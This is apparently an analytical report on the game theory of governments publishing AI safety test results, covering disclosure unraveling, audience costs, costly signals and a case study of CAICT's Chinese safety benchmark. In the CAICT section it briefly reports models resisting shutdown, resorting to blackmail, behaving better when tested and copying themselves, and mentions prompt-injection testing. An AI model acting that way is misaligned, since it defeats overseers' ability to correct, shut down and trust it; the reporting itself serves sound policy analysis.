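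Unraveling can also continue despite a fixed harm from publishing if very bad results are common. A government that publishes gains the difference between its own score and the average of all lower scores. If scores are evenly spread, this gain shrinks to nothing near the bottom, so the fixed harm eventually outweighs it. But if the worst results are disasters, even a government with a poor score may accept considerable harm to show that its result isn't one of them. This seems more likely for a measure of control failures than for a benchmark whose lowest possible score is zero.

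Bertomeu and colleagues also consider what happens when only the sender knows how much it would lose by publishing. Suppose half of all governments would lose 10 points and half would lose 30. The same reasoning leads readers to credit a silent government with a score of about 22. A government that scores 35 and would lose 10 publishes, since it keeps 25. One that scores 50 and would lose 30 stays silent, since it would keep only 20, and a rival would be wrong to rank it below the first.

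There is some evidence that costs vary in this way. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial amount of bad news in companies' earnings forecasts, although the model with one fixed cost predicts that companies would withhold it. Publishing may have cost some of these companies little, or even helped them. A government might similarly publish an embarrassing result because the report helps it win a budget or a new law.

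Kartik and colleagues ask whether a source discloses more when there is a second source. Suppose two institutes test the same model and each gets an imperfect indication of how capable it is. The second institute makes the first less willing to publish if publishing itself has a downside, and otherwise doesn't change what the first discloses.

Readers underrate an institute that stays silent to save the cost of publishing. In the earlier example, a silent government with a score just under 20 gets credit for only 10. A second institute's report will, on average, move readers closer to the truth, so silence does less damage to the first institute, which is then less likely to find publishing worth the expense. Kartik and colleagues find that readers can even end up knowing less than they would with one source.

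A second report on the same result makes hiding it less worthwhile when hiding is the choice that risks harm to the government, for example because a leak would cause a scandal. A government that only just prefers to hide a result despite that risk must be benefiting from readers who assume the result is better than it is. A second report would tend to correct that assumption. The effect is the opposite when publishing is the choice that risks harm. Several institutes now test the same models, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. Whether this makes each institute more open could depend on whether its government worries more about what publication reveals or about getting caught hiding something.

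### A rival that reacts only above a threshold

A rival is unlikely to respond to every extra point on a benchmark. It may do nothing until another state's models can threaten its networks, and then launch an expensive response. This sudden jump in the rival's response can stop unraveling even when publishing is free.

Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the government's reward at home equals the score its public believes. The rival imposes a loss of 80 on the government if it expects the score to be 70 or more, and otherwise does nothing. A government that publishes a 69 therefore gets 69, while one that publishes a 70 gets −10.

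Governments with scores of 70 or more would like readers to mistake them for weaker ones. They can do this by joining the low scorers in silence. Let t be the score below which the weaker governments stay silent. The silent group then consists of scores from 0 to t, which average t/2, and scores from 70 to 100, which average 85. Its overall average is

(t × t/2 + 30 × 85) / (t + 30).

A government with a score of exactly t does equally well whether or not it publishes, so this average must equal t. Rearranging gives t² + 60t = 5,100, so t is about 47.

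| True score | Payoff from publishing | Payoff from silence | What the government does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 47 | 0 to 47 | 47 | stays silent |
| 47 to 70 | 47 to 70 | 47 | publishes |
| 70 to 100 | −10 to 20 | 47 | stays silent |

Readers estimate an unpublished result at 47, which is too low to provoke the rival. No one can do better given what the others do, so this is an equilibrium. Only governments with results in the middle of the range publish, and they make up less than a quarter of the total.

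Out of 100 governments, about 77 stay silent, and 30 of those score 70 or more. A silent government therefore has about a 39% chance of scoring that high, compared with 30% before anyone decided whether to publish. A rival that knew only the usual unraveling argument would put that chance at zero. The public, however, overestimates the weakest governments, crediting them with a score of 47.

This outcome depends on the rival tolerating a 39% chance that it faces a highly capable state. A more nervous rival might respond whenever the chance is above one in three. Silent governments would then lose 80 too, so the most capable ones would do better to publish and at least get full credit at home.

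The loss from the rival's response must also be large for governments to stay silent. If it were 30 instead of 80, a government with a 70 could publish and keep 40, and one with a 100 would keep 70. The strongest governments would publish, and the silent group would then unravel, as audiences came to expect less of those still in it and more of them published in turn.

### What it would take for everyone to publish

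Even with a loss of 80, there is another equilibrium in which every government publishes, but it depends on what readers would believe about a government that unexpectedly kept quiet. The usual suspicion, that a silent government must have scored zero, isn't enough to sustain it, because a government that scored 75 gets −5 by publishing and would rather be thought to have scored zero.

Readers would also be wrong to assume that silence means the top score of 100. If they did, a silent government would gain 100 from the public and lose 80 because of the rival, leaving it with 20. A government with a score of 10 would then prefer to say nothing.

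Every government might as well publish if readers believe that a silent one scored exactly 70. Of the scores high enough to provoke the rival, 70 earns the least at home, so silence brings a payoff of −10, and no government can do worse than that by publishing. For all of them to publish, readers must assume the score that would be worst for the government, which here is neither the lowest nor the highest.

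Full disclosure would be much easier to sustain if each audience assumed the worst from its own point of view. If the public read silence as a 0 and the rival read it as a 90, a silent government would get −80, and no government would choose silence. Real audiences may well disagree like this, but the standard theory rules it out because in it both audiences have the same information and should draw the same conclusion.

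With shared beliefs, full disclosure is fragile, because a small drop in readers' suspicion leads governments with low and high scores back to silence. Suppose readers start to think that silence means a score of 65. The rival no longer responds to silence, so staying silent brings a government 65, and only those with scores from 65 to 70 still prefer to publish. The average score of the silent group is then about 49. If readers learn this and adjust, governments with scores between 49 and 70 will publish, and the average will fall to about 47.

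When a model has several equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues favour the one in which readers interpret silence most favourably, because a sender could propose that interpretation and readers would have reason to accept it. They prove this for a single audience. If the same idea applies here, the equilibrium to choose is the one in which silence brings 47, not the one in which it brings −10.

Accounting researchers have studied companies in much the same position. *Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types* (Feltham and Xie, 1992) models a manager who wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. Managers end up revealing some good and some bad news and withholding some of each. The competitor may also have private information about how expensive it would be to enter the market. A government's rival similarly knows best what its own countermeasures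 would cost, so the reporting government may have to guess the threshold instead of knowing that it is 70.

### Vague results

A result can be published without an exact figure. In *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users*, Newman and Sansing (1993) considered a company whose disclosures reach both its shareholders and a firm that might enter its market. The company wants to inform its shareholders without attracting the other firm, so it may give both only vague information.

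The same thing can happen when readers can check the vague statement. In the example with the threshold of 70, suppose an independent body will certify that a model scored at least 39, without giving the score. If all the governments that qualify ask for this certificate, their average score is 69.5. Because this is below 70, the rival doesn't respond, and each government gets 69.5 at home. Almost all of them do better this way than they could with silence or an exact score.

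Governments with scores below 39 can't get the certificate. They can no longer pass for strong ones by staying silent, so ordinary unraveling starts with the highest scorers in this group, and they all publish. The rival learns each of their scores exactly, but it knows only that about 49% of the governments with certificates have scores of 70 or more.

If the pass mark were 50, the average certified score would be 75, and the certificate alone would provoke the rival. A government that designs its own certification scheme therefore has a reason to set the pass mark low enough for many unremarkable models to pass. An outsider could easily attribute the low standard to a lack of ambition or pressure from industry, and might be right.

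### Not knowing which audience will matter

So far we have assumed that the government knows exactly how each audience will respond. In practice, a government may publish a report before an election and then find that a foreign crisis has made the rival's reaction far more important. Bond and Zeng (2022) show in *Silence is safest* that this uncertainty can lead a risk-averse sender to stay silent.

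Suppose the public and the rival are equally likely to be the audience that matters. If it is the public, the government's payoff is the score that readers believe. If it is the rival, the payoff is 100 minus that score. A government that publishes a 90 will get either 90 or 10, while one that publishes a 55 will get either 55 or 45. Both average 50, but the first takes a much bigger risk.

If silent governments come equally from the top and the bottom, readers will assume they score 50. Suppose readers also dislike silence and treat a silent government 5 points worse for it. A silent government then gets 45, whichever audience matters. A government that cared only about averages would publish, because publishing averages 50.

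A cautious government might accept the lower figure to avoid the gamble. A standard way to represent caution is to value each payoff at its square root, so that losing 40 points hurts more than gaining 40 helps. Silence is then worth √45, or about 6.7. Publishing a score s is worth the average of √s and √(100 − s), which exceeds 6.7 only if s is between 20 and 80. Governments in this range publish, and the rest stay silent. The silent group's scores average 50, as required.

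Neither caution nor uncertainty about which audience will matter is enough on its own to keep results unpublished. Governments that are uncertain but not cautious can still be ranked by how much they expect to gain from publishing, and the unraveling argument works through that ranking. Caution makes no difference to a government that knows which audience will matter, because it faces no gamble.

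Several predictions follow from Bond and Zeng's model, and the example illustrates some of them:

- Results in the middle come out, while very high and very low ones don't.
- More cautious senders disclose less. If the government in the example valued payoffs by their logarithms, which represents greater caution, silence would spread to scores below 28 and above 72.
- More cautious readers get more disclosure. If they treated silent governments 10 points worse instead of 5, only scores below 10 and above 90 would stay hidden.
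- Firms disclose less when the rules require any disclosure to be fully public.

If the last prediction is right, a law that forced a testing body to publish everything it showed to an ally could lead the body to show the ally less, even if the law was meant to increase openness.

*Silence is Safest*, by Bond and Zeng on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cites evidence from business schools and restaurants. Luca and Smith (2015) found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Bederson and colleagues (2017) found that the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones disclosed theirs to stand out from worse competitors.

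These patterns fit the prediction at the top of the scale, but they don't show that caution caused them. If diners already assume that a famous restaurant has a clean kitchen, displaying the certificate adds nothing and may even make the restaurant look insecure. Economists call this countersignaling, a term that appears in the restaurant study's title. Business schools and restaurants also have little to fear from an audience that punishes excellence, so their situation differs from that of a state with a dangerous model.

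Governments are plausibly cautious in this sense. An official who approves a report that causes a diplomatic row could lose their job, while one who approves a useful report may get little credit. But the model represents the government as a single decision-maker, when the testing body, the foreign ministry and the trade ministry could disagree about which results are risky.

### The case of CAICT's safety benchmark

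The AI safety benchmark run by CAICT, the Chinese think tank, once looked like a good example of selective reporting. *Abandoned?*, a 2025 issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compared the benchmark's updates. The first results, in April 2024, covered topics including "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025, published on 8 May, reported only hallucination, when a model makes up false information. Ding concluded that the scope had shrunk.

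A two-audience theory easily fits this pattern. Hallucination rates matter to banks and hospitals that might buy a model, but are of little use to a rival government. A finding that Chinese models seek power would alarm people at home and give foreign critics a useful quotation. A state body worried about both audiences would publish hallucination rates and withhold findings about power-seeking.

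However, Ding withdrew the claim in 2026, after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed. Together with CAICT's own reports, the translations give a fuller record:

| Date | What CAICT tested or published |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | First results, with categories that included appeals for power |
| Last quarter of 2024 | Nine multimodal and seven language models, tested against attacks such as prompt injection |
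| May 2025 | Update for the first quarter, on hallucination only |
| July 2025 | Safety of 15 models used for coding |
| January 2026 | Report with hallucination rates and a new testing framework |
| 2026 round | Announced tests of coding models, AI smartphones, AI agents and development platforms |

(Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model has to read.)

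CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, describes the more than 15,000 coding tests used in July 2025, which covered nine programming languages and 13 methods of attack. According to ChinAI, the 15 models tested came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk.

This is hard to reconcile with a policy of publishing only harmless results, because a rival's hackers would want to know which Chinese coding models follow malicious instructions. CAICT also published unfavorable results for Chinese models from other tests. Harmful output from one domestic reasoning model released in 2025 increased by 200% under attack. In a joint test with Ant Group, 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories. CAICT also reported hallucination rates above 10% for language models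 and above 30% for multimodal ones.

The simplest explanation for the May 2025 update is that CAICT covers different topics in different rounds. It had tested resistance to attacks a few months earlier and moved on to coding soon afterwards. Hallucination was also a sensible topic for a body that works closely with industry. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that all fifteen models tested had hallucination rates above 10%, and that the rates varied widely. The results would therefore have been useful to anyone choosing a model.

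CAICT also argues, in its 2026 report, that AI governance around the world has moved from large-scale risks towards the practical risks that hold back industry. It cites France's decision to call its 2025 summit an "action" summit and Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. The examples are real, and CAICT would not be the only body to follow this shift, though a state could use the trend as an excuse to drop awkward topics.

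### Names and missing categories

The record still deserves some suspicion, partly because CAICT doesn't name the models behind most of its results. Withholding the names protects Chinese companies from embarrassment and makes it harder for a foreign buyer or attacker to use the findings.

Leaving out the models' names doesn't protect the companies completely. Nine of the 15 coding models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, and only four of the 15 were in the two safest classes, so at least five Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. A rival can also download many of these companies' models and test them itself, so withholding the names may conceal more from ordinary customers than from a foreign intelligence service.

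CAICT also has a good, innocent reason to keep results anonymous, because it relies on companies to take part and fewer would do so if a bad result meant public embarrassment. Outside China, the AI industry consortium MLCommons, which publishes the *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, also left names off the scores from its Chinese-language benchmark because the test was still in development. A company with a good result can still advertise it. By the unraveling argument, the owner of the one model with "controllable risk" had a strong reason to do so, and customers could then wonder about the others.

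The risk classes resemble the vague certificates in the earlier example because both group together models with different scores. But the classes measure danger, while the certificates measured capability, and there is no evidence that CAICT chose the class boundaries with foreign readers in mind. Customers also tend to prefer four simple classes to a table of attack rates.

The later rounds described in the translations contain no new results on appeals for power, which is also suspicious. CAICT's 2026 report discusses models that resist being shut down or deceive their testers, but the models it names are American. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of cases. It also mentions research on unnamed reasoning models, with 32 to 671 billion parameters, that behave better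 when tested. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters.

American companies and evaluators have published a great deal about such behaviour, so American models are the obvious examples for any author, though a reader could take their use as an attempt to present loss of control as an American problem. CAICT has also repeated an unflattering result about a named Chinese model. Its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report on the AI industry, cites Fudan University tests in which 11 of 32 Chinese and foreign models could copy themselves, and lists Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B alongside Meta's Llama 3.1 among them.

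In the same report, CAICT admits that leading Chinese models are clearly behind foreign ones in reasoning. A state might publish this to calm a rival, but an institute might also publish it to give its own industry an honest assessment. The admission is therefore weak evidence of which audience CAICT had in mind.

Other researchers in China publish on the subjects that CAICT seems to have avoided. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for frontier risks, meaning the severe risks of the most advanced models. It tested more than twenty models and found widespread weaknesses, including in the categories for risky autonomy and catastrophic risks. The subject is evidently not off limits, and CAICT may have left it to researchers with more interest in it. Even then, what independent scientists publish would differ from what a ministry's think tank is willing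 to publish under its own name.

The record only weakly supports the theories of silence. They predict that extreme results will stay hidden, but CAICT published a count that included both its safest and its most dangerous classes. Most of what it withheld was names, and a voluntary testing scheme might withhold those even if no foreigner read its reports.

The 2026 round should provide a better test. CAICT's new framework has five parts: content, protection, applications, scenarios and "frontier" risks. Before this framework, a reader who saw no results on loss of control could reasonably suppose that CAICT hadn't tested for it. If CAICT now publishes results for coding models and smartphones but nothing under the frontier heading, that explanation becomes less convincing. That still wouldn't prove concealment, because companies may not have registered for the frontier tests. As Ding's correction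 shows, a foreign reader also first has to check that the missing results aren't in an untranslated Chinese-language report.

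## Audience costs: when a domestic public makes a safety claim believable abroad

A government that breaks a public promise about AI safety, or publishes a test result that turns out to be false, may suffer politically at home. An *audience cost* is the political harm a leader suffers when an audience sees them break a public commitment. If a rival can tell that this harm would be severe, it has a reason to believe the government's claims even when it can't check them.

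### Fearon's argument

The idea of audience costs comes from research on military threats. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. Backing down in public does a leader more political harm at home as the confrontation goes on, so a leader who keeps escalating shows how much they care about the outcome. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

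The argument rests on four premises:

1. The leader publicly commits to something definite.
2. The audience notices if the leader retreats.
3. The audience punishes the retreat itself, as well as any policy it dislikes.
4. The foreign state knows all this.

Suppose a government promises not to put a new model to military use until the model passes an independent safety test. Breaking the promise would be worth 4 to a careful government and 10 to a careless one, which worries less about accidents. Voters have an even chance of noticing a broken promise and would make either government lose 12 if they did, so the expected audience cost is 6. If the rival believes the promise, it slows its own programme, which is worth 5 to the government whether or not the government later keeps its word.

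| | Make no promise | Promise and keep it | Promise and break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful government | 4 | 5 | 5 + 4 − 6 = 3 |
| Careless government | 10 | 5 | 5 + 10 − 6 = 9 |

The careful government does best by making the promise and keeping it. The rival can believe the promise because a careless government would do better to promise nothing.

If the rival's slowdown were worth 8 instead of 5, the careless government would bluff, because it would get 12 by making a promise and then breaking it. A government gains from bluffing whenever being believed is worth more than the expected audience cost. But if that cost rose above 10, even a careless government would keep its promises, and the rival would no longer need to know which kind of government it faced. Audience costs can therefore reveal what a leader already wants to do or change what the leader will do later.

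This result depends heavily on the second premise. If voters had only a one-in-four chance of noticing a broken promise, the expected cost would be 3. Even the careful government would then gain by breaking its promise, so the rival should ignore the promise.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called this kind of commitment *tying hands*. He contrasted it with *sinking costs*, such as mobilising troops, which the leader pays for at the outset.

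### Promises and reports of fact

A government can break a promise such as "No release without passing this test." When it reports that a system passed, it makes no commitment that it could later break, so it gets into trouble only if someone finds out that the report was false.

A false report of fact is harder for the public to notice than a broken promise. Journalists can see when a model is released and compare that with what was promised. But a false test result looks like a true one until an employee leaks the real figure, someone repeats the test or the model causes an accident. By then the leader who approved the report may have left office.

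Punishment is also less certain, because a model can pass an honest test and still fail badly in use. Voters who learn that a report was wrong have to decide whether the government lied or just tested poorly. They will sometimes punish an honest government for a mistake, or excuse a dishonest one that says it made a mistake.

But even a small risk of exposure can matter. In the earlier example of subversion, a government with serious control failures was better off by 1 if it lied about them. Suppose exposure would make it worse off by 10 at home. If the chance of exposure is greater than one in ten, lying is worse for the government than admitting the failures, so both the public and the rival can believe what it says.

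Many promises also depend on a factual report. A government can technically keep its promise of "no release without passing this test" by making the test easier, and voters may not notice. A rival therefore has more reason to trust a promise that names the test and the pass mark in advance.

### Do voters punish inconsistency?

Most of the evidence concerns threats. In a 2007 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Tomz described a president who threatened to use force and then didn't. Approval was 16 percentage points lower than for a president who stayed out from the start. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) reports that 72% of Tomz's respondents said they disapproved because the president was inconsistent.

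A safety promise is usually a promise not to do something, so Levy and colleagues' own experiment is more relevant. They gave 2,226 Americans a scenario in which a foreign country invades its neighbour. In some versions, the president promised to stay out and then sent troops.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and did | 51% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% |
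| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% |

Among presidents who ended up doing the same thing, an empty threat lowered approval by 22 points and a broken promise by 12. So people seem to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint, though less than for making an empty threat.

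New information can excuse a broken promise, which makes safety promises less believable. In the experiment, a president who broke the promise and cited new information was only 2 points less popular than one who had threatened force all along, a difference that could easily be chance. The new information was that intervening served US interests and that military experts agreed. In an AI programme, this kind of excuse comes up all the time, for example whenever a rival releases a better model.

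Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". A promise tied to a named test would be less open to such a reading.

The size of the penalty is also uncertain because people may punish a leader for threatening force at all, as well as for failing to follow through. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call the punishment for making the threat a belligerence cost. Levy and colleagues' 22-point penalty may therefore overstate the punishment for inconsistency, because only the inconsistent president had made a threat. Their 12-point penalty may understate it, because in that comparison only the consistent president had made one.

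*Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports on a study, co-authored by Nicholas Sambanis, in which domestic audiences cared more about whether a leader seemed competent than about the nation's reputation. It concludes that earlier research overestimated audience costs. Voters' concern with competence might help a rival judge factual reports, since a government that publishes a badly wrong safety result looks incompetent even if nobody lied. But it gives a government less reason to keep a promise it can break without looking incompetent.

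### Would anyone notice?

Survey respondents learn about the broken promise from the survey itself, but real voters have to hear about it some other way. In *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, Potter and Baum (2010) argue that this requires an independent press.

A poll showing that most people worry about AI would not settle whether they would notice if their government broke a safety promise. People can be very worried without knowing what the government promised to test. To hold a broken promise against the government, they would also have to hear about it and mind it more than they liked the result.

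The United States meets some of the conditions for audience costs, since its press covers AI safety closely and members of Congress noticed when the government's testing centre stopped publishing. But Trump's voluntary safety pact came without an explanation of how the administration would monitor it. If nobody can tell whether a company has broken the pact, voters can't punish the president for allowing it, and a rival state has little reason to take the pact seriously.

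A government may not be able to raise audience costs by making its promise more dramatic. In research on military crises, Tomz found no sign that presidents could control the size of these costs before fighting began, according to *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011).

### The historical record

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any, which suggests that these costs matter less than Fearon thought.

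They looked for a public that opposed military action but still punished its leader for threatening it and then backing down. Such a case would separate anger about inconsistency from anger about policy, but they found no clear one. They concluded that in the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved an unusually clear ultimatum, a democratic leader backed down and escaped punishment.

Supporters of the theory reply that leaders who fear audience costs will avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so audiences will rarely punish them. Snyder and Borghard accept that this complicates the evidence but think the reply goes too far, because leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can see what happened to those leaders.

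Two of their explanations apply easily to AI. The first is that leaders like to keep their options open. They warn of "grave consequences" instead of saying what they will do, so they can later argue that the other side's action wasn't the kind they meant. A promise to release only models with "appropriate safeguards" leaves a similar way out.

The second is that people care more about what a policy achieves than about whether it matches an earlier statement. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union wasn't sending MiG fighters to Nicaragua. Snyder and Borghard expect that a public concerned with substance would be relieved by such a change. Voters might react the same way if a government skipped a promised safety test and released a useful model that caused no accidents.

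Snyder and Borghard's study doesn't rule out audience costs for safety promises, though, because it covers only threats made during a crisis and leaves out promises and commitments made well beforehand. A testing rule can stay in force for years, so a legislature or court may have time to hold the government to it.

They also doubt the fourth premise. People tend to see a foreign government as more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to character instead of domestic pressure. An authoritarian leader may therefore not consider what voters would do to a president who broke a promise. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) offers some contrary evidence from a survey experiment, in which members of Israel's parliament judged a leader's resolve partly by whether the leader had tied their hands or sunk costs. But these politicians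 face voters themselves, so the result is weaker evidence of how officials in Beijing would read an American promise.

### Audiences in autocracies

Fearon's conclusion about democracies suggests that a Chinese safety promise should carry less weight abroad than an American one. Survey experiments in China suggest a smaller difference. In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that respondents substantially disapproved of the government making empty threats and commitments, and worried about damage to China's international reputation. Li and Chen also describe several ways citizens can express disapproval without elections.

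Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, asked Chinese citizens about territorial and maritime disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, vague threats that turned out to be empty. If safety promises work the same way, Beijing could risk public disapproval by breaking a specific commitment, but not by failing to act on a general statement about responsible AI.

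These experiments show that people would disapprove of a broken promise if they knew about it. A government with strong control over the press can often keep them from finding out, and can discourage them from complaining when they do. For a promise to be credible abroad, foreigners must also be able to see that the leadership fears disapproval. For that reason, a Chinese promise that foreigners can check, such as one about an open-weight release, is probably more credible than one about a closed military system.

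### When the public wants toughness

A domestic audience can also make reassurance harder. Suppose a government is holding back its strongest model until it can control it. If it says so and its rival believes it, the rival slows down too, which is worth 3 to the government. But voters want their country to lead in AI, so announcing a delay would also lose the government 4. The government is better off keeping quiet or boasting, so it never makes the true report that would reassure its rival. A rival that hears only boasts can't tell whether the government is racing or just trying to please voters.

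If the rival's slowdown were worth 6, the government would publish the report even though it would lose 4 at home. But a government that was secretly racing would publish the same report if it also lost only 4, so the report wouldn't be convincing. The rival can believe the report only if a racing government would lose more than 6 by publishing it, perhaps because its supporters elected it to win the race.

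Britain's confrontation with France over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898 shows how a hardline public can shape what a government publishes. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, was inclined to be flexible, but according to Snyder and Borghard, the British public was furious about French encroachment and hardliners in the cabinet pressed him to stand firm. He published the diplomatic correspondence only after this pressure, which signalled to the French that he was not free to compromise. The French had reason to believe that Britain wouldn't give way, but the public's existing views explain this better than any fear that the public would punish the government for inconsistency.

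Similar pressure exists in China. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* says that public opinion appears to play a counterproductive role in Chinese foreign policy, and recommends that governments discuss that role as part of crisis control. The approval for bluster that Weiss and Dafoe found in their experiments also gives leaders a reason to sound tougher than they intend to be.

### What a domestic opposition reveals

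Opposition parties, like voters, can make a government's claim credible. An opposition party may know things that the government would like to hide, and it gains from making the government look bad. Kenneth Schultz modelled an opposition that knows how much a war would harm its country and can reveal this to a foreign rival. In his model, crises are less likely to end in war when both the government and the opposition can speak.

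Schultz assumed that the rival believed the opposition's statements because speaking out was costly for the opposition. Ramsay (2004), in *Politics at the Water's Edge*, asked where that cost would come from, since an opposition party doesn't command troops or make policy. He showed that the opposition's statements can be informative even if they are cheap talk, because voters and the rival both hear them.

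In Ramsay's model, two countries dispute a prize worth 1. A war under the current leader would cost the home country t, a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for more competent leaders. Both the leader and the opposition know t, but voters and the rival don't. The game then has four steps:

1. The opposition publicly endorses the leader or declines to.
2. The rival offers the home country a share of the prize.
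3. The leader accepts the offer or goes to war, which the home country wins with probability p.
4. Voters choose between the leader and the opposition.

War is worth p − t to the home country, so the leader accepts any offer of at least that much. If p is 0.6, a leader with a t of 0.1 demands at least half of the prize, while one with a t of 0.5 accepts a tenth. A rival who learns that the leader is competent therefore has to offer more.

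An endorsement from the opposition helps the country get a better offer, but it also makes the leader look competent to voters. Criticism improves the opposition's chances at the election but weakens the country abroad. A rival would learn nothing from an opposition that cared only about winning the election, because it would always criticise, or from one that cared only about the negotiations, because it would always endorse. An opposition that cares about both may choose according to what it knows.

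Ramsay gives the example of the Berlin blockade in 1948, when Thomas Dewey was running for president against Harry Truman. Truman's administration was so worried about what Dewey would say that it repeatedly sent a senior State Department official to ask Dewey's advisers for their support. In 1957, some months after the Suez crisis, a Conservative peer complained in the House of Lords that Cairo Radio had relayed nearly all of opposition leader Hugh Gaitskell's speeches but not the prime minister's.

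The value of an opposition party's support for a government's AI safety claim would depend largely on what the party had seen. If its legislators had read the full test results and still backed the claim that a model was under control, they would be giving up an easy way to attack the government, and a rival state could reasonably take their support as evidence. Their support would add little if they had read only the public summary. A government that briefs its opponents on secret tests may therefore gain credibility abroad, at the risk that they will reveal a bad result.

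### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied the idea of costly signals to AI. It used four types of signal, which differ in when the sender incurs a loss and whether that loss depends on what the sender does later.

| Type | When the sender pays | Does later behaviour change the price? | Example in AI |
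|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continued verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can recover some of it | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) added the last two types to Fearon's original two. Quek found in experiments that all four can make a sender more credible when the costs are high, but that reducible costs can do so even when they are low.

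It is less clear whether the examples in the table would convince a rival. A test facility is expensive, but a careless state might build one too, because the same equipment shows what a model can do as well as how it fails. A public commitment to test models constrains a government only if somebody at home would punish it for skipping the tests. Imbrie and colleagues also point out that private companies lead much of the work on AI and may want different things from their governments. A government can therefore make promises about models it doesn't control.

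### Promises about much more powerful AI

Patell and Guest (2026) consider a much harder promise in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They suppose the United States might develop AI so far ahead of everyone else's that it could threaten other states' survival. Rivals who feared this might attack first, so the United States would want to convince them that it would not use its advantage that way.

Audience costs look weak here. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to deal with the state later, but a state this powerful might no longer need them. Patell and Guest do cite a 2025 survey experiment from which Takei concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. But audience costs that make an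 ordinary promise credible may be far too small to do the same for this one.

If breaking a promise would gain a government 10 today but carry an audience cost of 12, a rival can rely on the promise. If more powerful AI raises the gain to 100, the same audience cost is too small to deter the government from breaking it. This has been called the *power shift* problem.

The *type shift* problem is that the government may change. Voters may elect a new leader, or the current one may become more aggressive once domination seems possible. Even a rival that correctly judges today's leaders to be peaceful can't be sure the government will stay peaceful.

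Sunk costs don't make a safety claim believable either. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a restrained government, while an aggressive one gains the same 10 plus another 50 from dominating its rivals afterwards. The aggressive government will accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would, so the rival can't tell them apart. Installment costs fail for much the same reason.

Reducible costs are more promising, because the government loses something concrete if it breaks its word, whatever voters think. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them. It is hard to make the loss large enough and still get politicians to agree to it.

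Patell and Guest also suggest strengthening audience costs by giving Congress more say over the use of force. Such a law would need careful wording to cover attacks by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The proposed War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, for example, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week.

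They don't think the task is hopeless, because a real rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. A modest signal could then be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

An ordinary safety promise, such as delaying a release for a month to finish a test, requires far less of voters and the government. The same two problems still apply on a smaller scale, because a delay becomes more expensive as models become more valuable, and a new administration may not feel bound by the old one's rules. A rival therefore has more reason to trust a promise that falls due soon, while the leader who made it is still in office.

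## Reassuring allies with safety results

Before an allied government runs its hospitals or air defences on another state's model, it wants to know whether the model is safe to depend on, whether the owner will tell it when that changes, and whether the owner will keep sharing access. One assurance doesn't guarantee the others, because a state can build a reliable model and hide its accidents, or report every accident and later cut off its allies' access.

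The same announcement can reassure an ally and alarm a rival. Suppose a state announces that its model stopped 19 out of 20 attacks on a military network, and that allied defence ministries will get each new version a month before anyone else. The ally learns that the model works and that its supply is secure, but the rival now has a reason to speed up its programme, because its attacks would probably fail and the alliance will be a month ahead.

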